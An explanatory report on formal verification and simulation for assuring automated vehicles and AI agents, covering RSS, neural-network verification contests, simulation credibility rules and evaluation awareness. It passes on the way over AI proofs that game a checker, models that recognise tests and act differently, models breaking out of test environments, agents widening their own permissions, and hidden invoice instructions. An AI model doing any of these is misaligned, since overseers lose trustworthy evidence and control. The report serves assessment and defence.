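The best-known formal rules for driving are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. One of them sets the minimum gap to the vehicle ahead:

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. During that time, the rear vehicle may accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front vehicle brakes no harder than b_max.

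Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it starts to brake, and is then travelling at 22 m/s. It needs another 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car keeps at least this gap and responds as assumed, it cannot run into the front car.

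The guarantee depends on the assumptions, and changing them changes the gap a great deal:

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Values above | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s instead of 1 | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 48.2 m |
| All three changes | 13.7 m |

The proof holds equally for 56.5 metres and 13.7 metres, so a clause that requires compliance with RSS but lets the developer choose the values requires very little.

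IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering society IEEE, lists the assumptions a safety model must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. Jack Weast of Intel, Mobileye's owner, chaired the group that wrote it. The standard lists the assumptions but does not set values for them, and developers may use RSS or another model. A law that cites IEEE 2846 would therefore ensure that the developer has considered sudden braking, but an authority would still have to set or approve the value of b_max.

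Cautious values also have a drawback, because they lengthen the gap the shuttle must keep. At 30 km/h the formula gives a gap of about 18 metres. If passengers are standing and the shuttle can brake at only 2.4 m/s², the figure the EU assumes for its cut-in rule, the gap grows to about 27 metres. In a town centre, other drivers would keep pulling into a gap that size, and the shuttle would have to drop back each time.

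*Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) raises a similar objection, calling the formal driving models from Mobileye and the Technical University of Munich useful but insufficient. It argues that near a child playing beside parked cars, the most recent formulation would imply a speed of just 10 to 15 mph, although people drive safely there at 20 to 25 mph. But those drivers may be unable to stop if the child runs out, and may be accepting a small risk. If so, the formula has exposed a choice about how much risk to accept, which traffic law leaves vague and a regulator would have to make openly.

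Koopman and colleagues also proposed a machine-readable highway code that includes the exceptions to each rule, such as when a vehicle may cross the centre line to pass an obstruction. Without that exception, a shuttle proven never to cross the line could be stuck behind a parked van until the van moved.

### Why the proof assumes correct perception

The formula uses the other vehicle's speed and the size of the gap, and the planner gets both from the perception software. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s but the software estimates 20 m/s. The safe gap is 67.4 metres, but the planner keeps only 56.5. A crash is possible even though the planner has followed the rule exactly. If the software fails to detect the car, the planner won't apply the rule to it.

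The developer can write the proof to allow for perception errors up to a set limit. If the software may overestimate the front car's speed by up to 1 m/s and the gap by up to 2 metres, the planner has to keep about 61 metres behind that car. Tests then have to show how often the perception software stays within those limits in good light, rain and low sun. It makes sense to test perception and use the proof for the planner's decisions, because no one can describe perception in a formula.

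A formal proof also requires a planner that is separate from the rest of the system. Koopman and colleagues favoured designs with an identifiable decision-making component, because engineers can formally check its decisions against those a human driver should make. Some newer systems have no such component because they use one neural network from camera to steering wheel. Their developers could add a runtime monitor, a small program that checks the gap to the vehicle ahead many times a second and brakes when it becomes too short. They would then prove the rule for the monitor.

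### How large a network tools can verify

Proofs about the perception network itself are much harder to get. Research groups have compared their tools each year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Eleven teams entered thirteen tools in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

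Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Many of the properties concern local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same for every input close to a given one. For an image, "close" usually means that each pixel may change by a few of its 255 brightness steps. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, covers local robustness properties.

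The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. That figure says little about commercial products, because the people who propose the problems often adapt them to the tools. The results for individual networks are more informative:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
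| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Filter for chatbot questions | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

These results are for α,β-CROWN alone. For VGG-16, it proved every property, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 values in the image. It left more than a third of the problems undecided for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain more complicated operations than a plain ReLU network, and these are harder to enclose in simple shapes. A clause requiring proofs for "networks of up to 100 million parameters" would use the wrong criterion, because a network's design and the range of inputs matter more than its size.

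In 36 of the 45 traffic-sign problems, α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered image that changed the network's answer, though no tool proved any property. The shuttle's developer would want to know about such errors before release, so a formal tool can be worth running even when it produces no proof.

Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but it usually makes it less accurate. One network in the competition, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, is right about 84% of the time on ordinary images, and a tool can prove that it stays right for 66% of them when pixels change by up to two steps. When its developers trained the same design to resist changes of eight steps, those figures fell to 57% and 35%.

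Such properties also do not match what happens in a street. One of the benchmarks covers object recognition when a camera moves, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, says that rain and fog do not fit the usual limits on pixel changes. A proof of local robustness covers only small disturbances, so it should not count as evidence that the shuttle recognises pedestrians.

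Verifying a network alone also does not show how its decisions affect the vehicle over time. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) reports on a separate competition for closed-loop systems, in which a network controls a moving system and each action changes the next input. For a cruise-control network, a proof that the car keeps its distance for the next ten seconds is stronger than a proof that each command is reasonable.

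### Whether to trust the tool

Verification tools are programs and have bugs. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, but in 2026 eight of the thirteen tools still gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one. Many of these errors were invalid counterexamples, which would waste a developer's time without making anyone less safe.

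False proofs are more dangerous than false counterexamples and harder to detect. The organisers check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they have no comparable check for a proof, so a false one usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples and warned that it might not reveal unsound tools, so ACT may have found a better method, or some of its proofs may be false.

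To remedy this, the tool can output its proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) built such a checker for proofs from the verifier Marabou. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. A standard could already require such proofs for small networks, or else require two independently written tools to agree.

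Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods use exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each operation, and different processors may round differently. A property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may therefore fail on the shuttle's computer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this by checking the program code that runs the network. It provides 912 pieces of code, from single operations to whole networks, with known correct answers, so developers can test whether a tool handles rounding properly. A clause on a shuttle component would only need to require a safety margin larger than the rounding error measured on the actual hardware.

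### Language models

No one can yet verify a whole language model of useful size, partly because the range of possible inputs is so large. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can receive about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try all of them. Verification becomes practical only if the permitted inputs follow a structure that a tool can describe compactly, as the fields of a payment form do.

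Researchers have instead verified individual parts of small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives proven limits for the early attention layers of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Attention layers determine how strongly each word influences the others.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a language model's internal workings. A safety auditor might use one to check whether a model is processing information about growing a pathogen. For single layers of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the simplified network can differ from the original when someone replaces words with synonyms. The differences were large, especially in later layers. Special training reduced the proven limit by about 90% in the retrained layer.

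One proposal is to verify a whole model block by block, proving that every possible output of one block lies within the range already verified for the next. For the GPT-2 layer examined in that work, the verified range is still about five times too small. GPT-2 is also less stable than a proof would require, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic and predicts that tools will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Even then, someone would have to be able to write the property down.

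The competition's filter for chatbot questions illustrates this last difficulty. It comes from work on recognising when users ask for medical advice or ask whether they are talking to a machine. To cover rephrased questions, researchers convert each version of a sentence into 30 numbers and draw a box around the results. The tool checks every point in the box, but some points correspond to no sentence, and some rephrasings fall outside the box. A proof about the box is therefore only indirect evidence of how the filter will handle what people type.

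### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want developers to provide proofs for the most capable AI systems despite these limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues for an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

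The main argument for requiring formal methods is that testing cannot rule out failures that are rare or that appear only outside the test. A capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends, whereas a proof doesn't depend on observing the model misbehave.

Formal methods do not always require verifying a huge network. If an AI system designs a controller for a power grid, the verifier can check the controller without examining how the AI designed it. The controller can be reliable even if the AI is not, because a bad design would fail the check.

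Critics reply that the specification and the world model are the hard part. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argued that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that the most serious threats are too complex to model well enough. *Science of Safe AI*, which came out of a workshop, does not oppose formal methods, but it also reports that verification often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning. It lists languages for writing safety specifications among the open research problems.

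For the payment agent from the previous section, the rule "never pay more than €500" needs almost no world model, because the amount is a number in the payment order. The difficulty begins with "never pay a fraudulent invoice", which needs a model of which suppliers are honest. For an AI system that designs medicines, "never propose a toxic molecule" needs a model of the human body, and any mistake in that model carries over to the proof.

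Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism by allowing for uncertain world models and specifications of varying strictness. But a proof that harm is unlikely according to an uncertain model may offer little more assurance than a good statistical test. The critics are more convincing about general-purpose assistants, whose surroundings include everyone who uses them. The proposal is much stronger for systems that act through a narrow, engineered interface, such as a power grid or a bank's payment system.

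### How far AI-written proofs change the cost

Formal methods used to be too expensive for most software. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The work took around 20 person-years, including developing the tools. A standard could hardly demand that much work of every supplier, which may help explain why formal verification gets at most a single plus in the ISO 26262 table.

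AI has since taken over much of this work. AI systems now write research-level mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The checker is a small program that accepts only valid steps, so it does not matter whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to put their own proofs into Lean, a widely used proof checker.

AI can write the verification tools as well. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026, ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years, and settled 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers. That record is a weaker guarantee than a checked proof, because nobody has proved that Vibecheck itself is correct.

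AI saves the most proof-writing effort on conventional software, such as the shuttle's door controls or the program that checks an agent's permissions. A developer can ask an AI system to write the code and the proof together, and a failed attempt wastes little effort. A standard can now reasonably require proofs for small, critical programs of this kind, where it would once have accepted code inspection.

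The saving is smaller for neural networks. Better tools will let developers verify more, but the number of cases to check still grows very quickly with each added neuron. General-purpose proof checkers also handle large volumes of numbers poorly, and Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing a network down in one may crash the checker.

When proofs become easier to produce, so do worthless ones, and someone still has to decide what to prove. An AI system that has to prove "if the doors are open, the motor is off" might write a program in which the door variable always reads "closed". The proof would pass the checker. An assessor should therefore spend less time on the proof and more on the property and the model. A useful check is to have the developer put a known fault into the code, such as a missing door lock, and confirm that the proof then fails.

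### Clauses that a standard could contain today

A planner rule is a good candidate for required proof if the authority sets the response times and braking rates. A clause might read: "The developer shall prove that the planner, or a monitor that can override it, maintains the minimum following distance at all speeds in the operational design domain (ODD), using the response times and braking rates in the annex. The developer shall state the largest perception error that the proof allows, and show by testing how often the perception software exceeds it." The clause applies equally to a conventional planner and to a neural network with a monitor.

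Runtime monitors also suit other AI systems. A monitor for a software agent can check each action before the agent takes it and block any that breaks a rule. But it can only enforce rules about things it can observe. *Science of Safe AI* identifies the lack of ground truth during operation as the main limit of monitoring. The payment agent's monitor can check whether an amount is above €500, but not whether the supplier delivered the goods.

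Access controls are the easiest case, since permissions are already precise rules. Amazon has for years used solvers to check who can reach customers' data in its cloud. A clause for agents could read: "The developer shall prove that no sequence of actions available to the agent can exceed its stated permissions, including the permission to change permissions." The last phrase is needed because an agent that can grant itself new permissions has no real limits. The proof would assume that the operating system and other software enforce the rules correctly, so the standard should also require the developer to list those components.

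A standard can require developers to measure and report local robustness, and set a pass mark only for small networks. The developer would run a verification tool on a sample of inputs chosen by the assessor, then report the shares for which robustness was proved, disproved or left undecided. Counting undecided cases as passes would reward developers for using weak tools or short time limits.

Some clauses would sound stronger but cannot be met, because nobody can write the property precisely or because no tool can handle the system. For each of these, a standard can require a narrower proof and leave the rest to testing:

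| Clause that no developer can meet yet | Narrower proof | What remains to test |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that the shuttle never hits a pedestrian | The planner brakes for every pedestrian that the perception software reports in time | How often the software misses or misplaces a pedestrian |
| Prove that a language model never helps anyone build a weapon | Every answer passes through the safety filter before the user sees it | How often the filter lets a dangerous answer through |
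| Prove that an agent always serves its user's interests | The agent cannot exceed its permissions | Which choices it makes within them |

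## Requiring simulation and showing that it can be trusted

The narrower proofs don't establish how often failures happen, such as how often the shuttle's perception software misses a pedestrian. The developer has to count failures to find out, and rare ones take too long to collect on a road. Simulation can supply enough runs, but a clause that requires it should also require a credibility assessment, which checks that the simulation is accurate enough for the conclusion drawn from it.

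### What is real at each level

During development, engineers gradually replace simulated parts with real ones. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a non-binding guide from the European Commission's research centre, lists which parts are real in each test set-up.

| Level | What is real | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The driving software, on an ordinary computer | The vehicle's own computers and their delays, the sensors, the brakes |
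| Hardware in the loop | The software and the electronics it will run on | The vehicle's motion and tyres, and usually the sensors |
| Vehicle in the loop | The whole vehicle, on a test bed or a track | Other road users, and often the sensors' view of them |

The delays alone can change a result. Suppose the shuttle's planner reacts within 50 milliseconds on a desktop computer but takes 200 on the shuttle's own computer, which also handles the doors and cameras. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels another 1.25 metres in the extra 150 milliseconds. Only hardware-in-the-loop tests or later tests would reveal the extra delay.

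Despite its name, a vehicle-in-the-loop test may not test the whole vehicle. On a track, engineers usually send the planner a list of virtual objects, so the shuttle brakes for a simulated child while its cameras film an empty road. On a test bed, they can instead send artificial signals to the sensors. A clause that requires vehicle-in-the-loop tests without specifying how the virtual objects reach the vehicle may leave the sensors untested.

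Simulated sensors also come in several grades. The simplest kind reads the position of every object from the simulator, so the shuttle always detects the man in the pale coat. A better kind misses some objects at random, at a rate that depends on their shape and material and on the weather. The most detailed kind calculates how light or radar waves travel through the scene. Ciuffo and colleagues want the most detailed kind wherever perception is critical to the test. A million runs with the simplest kind would test the planner thoroughly but would not show how low sun affects detection.

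Tests also differ in whether the surroundings react. In open-loop testing, the software receives a recording that its decisions can't change. If the shuttle brakes earlier than the recorded vehicle did, the car behind doesn't respond and may drive straight through it. In closed-loop testing, simulated road users respond. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared open-loop scores with driving in a simulator and found that two systems with the same prediction error could drive very differently. Open-loop tests are suitable for checking detection, but a claim about avoiding collisions needs closed-loop testing.

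### How many runs a rare failure takes

If a failure has probability p and the developer runs n independent simulations, the relative error of the estimate of p is about 1/√(n·p). An error of 10% therefore requires n·p = 100, or about a hundred observed failures. For a one-in-a-million failure, this takes 100 million runs.

At ten seconds a run, one computer would need about 32 years, and a thousand computers would need twelve days. A large company could do that once, but probably not after every software update. Many crashes are also rarer, so they would need even more runs. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash between one in a million and one in a billion per time step, and notes that even extremely large datasets give noisy estimates at such rates. At one in a billion, reducing the error to 10% takes 100 billion time steps.

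Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous events more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose the shuttle crashes only when another driver cuts in very close and then brakes hard. The first happens on one trip in 1,000, and the second follows in one out of 1,000 such cases. The simulator raises both to one in ten:

| | Natural traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
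| Close cut-in | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Hard braking after a close cut-in | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Runs needed for 10% error | 100 million | About 10,000 |

The weight is a run's probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. Each of the two events is a hundred times more frequent in the altered traffic, so each crash counts as 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 of a crash. In 10,000 runs the developer sees about a hundred crashes, which together count as 0.01 of a crash. Dividing by 10,000 runs gives a crash rate of one in a million runs.

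The saving depends on the assumption that every crash has the same weight. That holds in the example because the developer knew in advance how crashes happen and altered exactly those events. Suppose the shuttle also crashes once in a million trips when a child runs out between parked vans, and the developer left that event at its natural rate. There is a 99% chance that 10,000 runs won't include it. The developer would then report one crash in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, when the true rate is two in a million. If the child did appear in one run, that run would have a weight of about 1.1 and would raise the estimate more than a hundredfold.

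The weights are also only as accurate as the natural frequencies used to calculate them. If drivers in this town brake hard after one in 500 close cut-ins, the real crash rate is twice the estimate, no matter how many simulations the developer runs. An assessor should ask where the natural frequencies come from and what share of the estimate the few heaviest runs supply, because if one run supplies half of it, the result depends mostly on chance.

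### Accelerated testing in practice

The best-known demonstration is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained simulated drivers to choose the moment and manoeuvre most likely to cause a crash. Nearly all driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data. They then ran a vehicle-in-the-loop test, driving a real automated car among virtual vehicles on a highway track and an urban track. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic.

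Liu and colleagues used the same approach for the simulated town traffic in which Autoware.Universe stopped at a green light. At each moment, the simulator picks the vehicle that could most endanger the automated one and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the others drive naturally. Therefore, crashes that require two drivers to do something unusual at the same moment stay rare.

The simulator uses a simplified model of the automated vehicle to choose which manoeuvres to make more likely, and that model can be wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore mix the altered behaviour with natural behaviour. If natural behaviour makes up 10% of the mixture, the weight of any single choice of manoeuvre cannot exceed ten, which limits how far one unexpected crash can distort the estimate. However, the weights multiply over a run, so the limit becomes looser as the run gets longer.

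*TeraSim* (2025) uses the method in a larger simulator and tunes the traffic until its accident rate is consistent with real statistics. This makes the simulation more realistic, but the matching accident rate no longer shows that the simulation is right. Developers then have to compare something else, such as the mix of crash types. Liu and colleagues checked both the crash rate and the mix of types for their own traffic model.

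A speed-up of 100,000 is not evidence of accuracy. A developer can confirm the statistics by comparing accelerated runs with a very large number of unaccelerated ones in the same simulator, but only measurements from real roads can confirm that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

### The EU's credibility assessment, step by step

Part 4 of Annex III to the EU regulation on driverless vehicles, as the European Commission adopted it in 2022, sets out how a manufacturer justifies its simulation. The shuttle company, for example, might want to use simulation to show that its vehicle stops for pedestrians on wet streets. The manufacturer documents everything in a "simulation handbook" and delivers it with the matching version of the software. The authority examines the handbook and may run its own physical tests.

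First, the company states what it will use the simulation for, which assumptions it made and where the results stop being valid. It might claim, for example, that the results are valid at speeds up to 30 km/h on wet asphalt without standing water. It also assesses how much depends on the simulation. A simulation that only helps engineers choose which track tests to run needs less scrutiny than one that replaces track tests.

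The company must then record its input data and show where the data came from, how it used them to tune the models, and how measurement errors affect the result. A simulation can't be more accurate than the measurements behind it, so if the company's equipment locates the shuttle to within half a metre, the company can't claim stopping distances accurate to ten centimetres. It must also store every version of the toolchain that produced evidence for approval. If a model includes randomness, the company must be able to repeat a run exactly so that an investigator can replay a crash.

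Staff competence also matters, both for the people who validate the simulation and for those who use it. Someone who doesn't know that the tyre model was never tested on ice may use it to simulate driving on ice. The guide by Ciuffo and colleagues includes a competence scale based on NASA practice, from 0 for no evidence to 4 for extensive experience with the particular simulation. However, the regulation relies on the manufacturer's own quality management to demonstrate competence. One muddled sentence in the regulation seems to forbid the authority from replacing the manufacturer's judgement of its staff with its own, and a drafter should leave that sentence out.

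The company next verifies the simulation itself by checking that the program correctly solves the equations its designers chose. If the program updates the shuttle's position every tenth of a second, the vehicle jumps 83 centimetres at a time at 30 km/h. The company can halve the interval and see whether the stopping distance changes. It also varies each input slightly to see which ones affect the result most. Tyre grip will probably matter most for stopping on a wet street, so the company should measure it with particular care.

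Validation then compares the simulation with physical tests. The regulation sets no general threshold for agreement, and Ciuffo and colleagues explain that toolchains vary too much for a single threshold to be practical. The manufacturer proposes a tolerance and justifies why it suits the purpose of the test.

Last, the company estimates how uncertain the result is. It can run the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, which gives a range of stopping distances. The company must then add a safety margin that reflects this uncertainty. If the simulated shuttle stops one metre short of the pedestrian but the uncertainty is 1.5 metres, the run should not count as a pass.

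The rules are less clear about conditions outside the validated range. The regulation requires enough validation scenarios for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner" in other scenarios. Under the guide, the manufacturer should set limits within which the simulation is credible. The guide's approach is safer, because a simulation's agreement with tests at 20 and 30 km/h on wet asphalt is weak evidence that it is accurate at 30 km/h on wet cobblestones.

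### When a good match proves little

Ciuffo and colleagues describe several measures of agreement, and a simulation can do well on one and badly on another. For example, if the real shuttle needs 10, 20 and 30 metres to stop from three speeds and the simulated one needs 8, 16 and 24, the two sets of distances are perfectly correlated, but every simulated distance is 20% too short.

| Measure | Result | Impression |
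|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.0 | Perfect |
| Root mean square error | 4.3 m | Poor |
| Largest error | 6 m | Poor |

The correlation is perfect because it only measures whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The simulated shuttle still stops 20% too early every time, an error in the dangerous direction. A clause that requires "high correlation with physical tests" would let this simulation pass, so it should limit the largest error instead.

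Preparing the data can also hide errors. Before comparing two recordings, engineers often line them up at the moment when each signal reaches a set level. If the simulated brakes respond 0.2 seconds too soon, this removes the difference, even though a vehicle at 30 km/h travels 1.7 metres in that time. The developer should report such timing differences separately.

Statistical tests also have a weakness, because a company could improve its chances of passing by doing fewer track tests. The guide assumes the simulation is accurate unless there is enough evidence against it, and a few physical runs rarely provide enough. Suppose the real shuttle needs on average 1.5 metres more to stop than the simulated one, and its stopping distance has a standard deviation of 1 metre. A t-test at the usual 5% level would not reject the simulation after three runs, but would after ten.

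Reversing the burden of proof removes that incentive. The developer would calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and the whole interval would have to lie within the tolerance. The interval is −1 to 4 metres after three runs and 0.8 to 2.2 metres after ten. With a tolerance of 2.5 metres, the developer would fail after three runs and pass after ten, so it would have a reason to do more runs.

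An average score can also hide a serious weakness. One scheme in the guide grades six aspects of a simulation from 0 to 3 and reports the lowest, average and highest grades. A simulation with top grades for five aspects and a zero for validation would average 2.5, even though nobody had properly compared it with a real vehicle. An assessor should set a minimum grade for each aspect.

### Physical tests that simulation may not replace

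Under the EU regulation, type-approval testing "may not be based solely on computer simulations", however credible the simulation is. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they fit the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The guide describes a "full credit" level at which simulation replaces physical tests for certification, but the guide isn't binding and cannot override the regulation. The company can still use simulation for the thousands of variations that would take too long to test physically.

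The credibility criteria in the new UN rules, which UN News describes as strict, concern documentation more than accuracy. Elliot London explains in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to document assumptions, uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no level of accuracy and expects quality in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software. The title overstates the law, because the regulation binds manufacturers only once a country has adopted it.

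Shortly before the vote, the drafters proposed a duty to document scope and limitations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this duty would apply to each simulation toolchain separately. That is useful because a company may use one simulator for traffic and another for cameras, and a general statement that "the simulation has been validated" would not show that the camera simulator can reproduce glare.

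Authorities may also want to use simulation for their own checks. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission proposal from April 2026 under which confirmatory tests could be virtual, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. This would let an authority run many more tests. But if the authority uses the manufacturer's toolchain, any error in the simulated brakes affects both the manufacturer's evidence and the check on it. A drafter who allows virtual confirmatory tests should require either a separate simulator or physical repeats of some tests.

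A clause based on these rules could read: "The developer shall state the conditions in which it claims each toolchain is valid, and compare each toolchain with physical tests that it did not use for tuning. It shall report the largest error and add at least that error to the pass mark. Results from outside the stated conditions shall not count." Ciuffo and colleagues recommend separating tuning from validation, but only as guidance.

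### How large the gap has been

Few published studies have run the same scenarios in a simulator and on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did so in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a car that ran the open-source driving software Apollo. They simulated many versions of a pedestrian crossing the road, sorted them into safe and unsafe, and repeated a selection at a test site in California with a dummy as the pedestrian. About 63% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and about 93% of the safe cases were also safe there.

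When the simulator predicts a danger that does not occur on the track, engineers lose time, but when it wrongly predicts that a case is safe, a developer who relies on it would release a fault. The simulator made this second error in about one in fifteen cases. The sample was small and concentrated on difficult situations, so the rate in ordinary traffic would presumably be much lower. Even so, a simulator that gave a false "safe" in one run out of 10,000 could not, by itself, support a claim about one-in-a-million crashes.

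Simulations can also misrepresent other road users. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies behavioural, kinematic and distributional biases in simulated crashes, meaning that drivers may not act like real people, vehicles may not move like real ones, and the mix of crashes may be wrong. Its method retrieves real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated traffic. This helps only with the kinds of crash already on record, and crashes between people and driverless shuttles are still a small share of those records.

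### Simulated users, tools and workplaces

Developers of software agents also build simulated surroundings, and these have levels much like those for vehicles. The payment agent could run in any of three:

| Set-up | What is real | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes the bank's replies | The agent | The bank's actual rules and faults |
| Real banking software with invented accounts | The agent and the software | Real suppliers, and the habits of real staff |
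| A replay of last year's invoices | The agent and the documents | Any reaction to a choice that last year's staff did not make |

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) built the first kind of set-up, ToolEmu, to find dangerous behaviour without programming each tool by hand. A language model simulated the tools, including bank accounts and door locks. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could have happened with real tools. That figure roughly measures the simulation-to-reality gap for agents, but it rests on human judgement rather than on repeating the failures with real tools, and it leaves out failures that the simulation missed.

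Simulated users are just as important. In τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to help while following the company's policy. The test compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one, so a polite conversation that ends in the wrong refund counts as a failure. When the researchers repeated tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. A single run would therefore have overstated its reliability.

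Simulated customers usually explain the problem clearly and answer every question, while real customers lose their order numbers, change their minds and forward long email chains with the important details at the bottom. A developer can check simulated customers by comparing their messages with real ones for length, missing details and number of corrections, much as a vehicle developer checks simulated drivers against real ones.

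*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm with its own chat system, file storage and project tracker. Language models play the agent's colleagues, so the agent can make mistakes that a test with a single user would not reveal, such as asking the wrong person for help or misreading a reply. The developer has to isolate the simulated workplace from real systems, because models have broken out of test environments.

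Importance sampling is harder to apply to language models. A tester can easily make hidden instructions in invoices a thousand times more common in a test, but converting the result into an overall failure rate requires knowing how often they occur naturally and in what wording. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) avoided this problem by defining the distribution of inputs mathematically. For small models, importance sampling then estimated the probability of very rare outputs better than plain sampling did. Inputs from real users follow no such formula, so the developer of the payment agent should report the failure rate for each type of attack and not combine them into a single figure for all use.

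### When a system recognises the test

Simulation provides evidence about how a system will behave after release only if the system behaves the same way in simulation as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, their software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. On a laboratory test bed, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. In 2013, two years before the agency announced the violation, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from two of the cars on ordinary roads. One emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

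Engineers at Volkswagen wrote that software on purpose. A language model can learn from its training data to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and researchers call this evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes between the ability to tell a test from ordinary use and the tendency to think about that difference and act on it. A model can have the ability without it affecting the model's behaviour.

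Most measurements concern a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use, and they often use a figure called AUROC. This is the chance that the model gives a transcript from a test a higher score than one from ordinary use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* cites earlier work by Needham and colleagues, who used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

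A model may also internally distinguish tests from ordinary prompts without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of six models. In every model, the best probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probes may also pick up differences in topic or style between the two sets of prompts.

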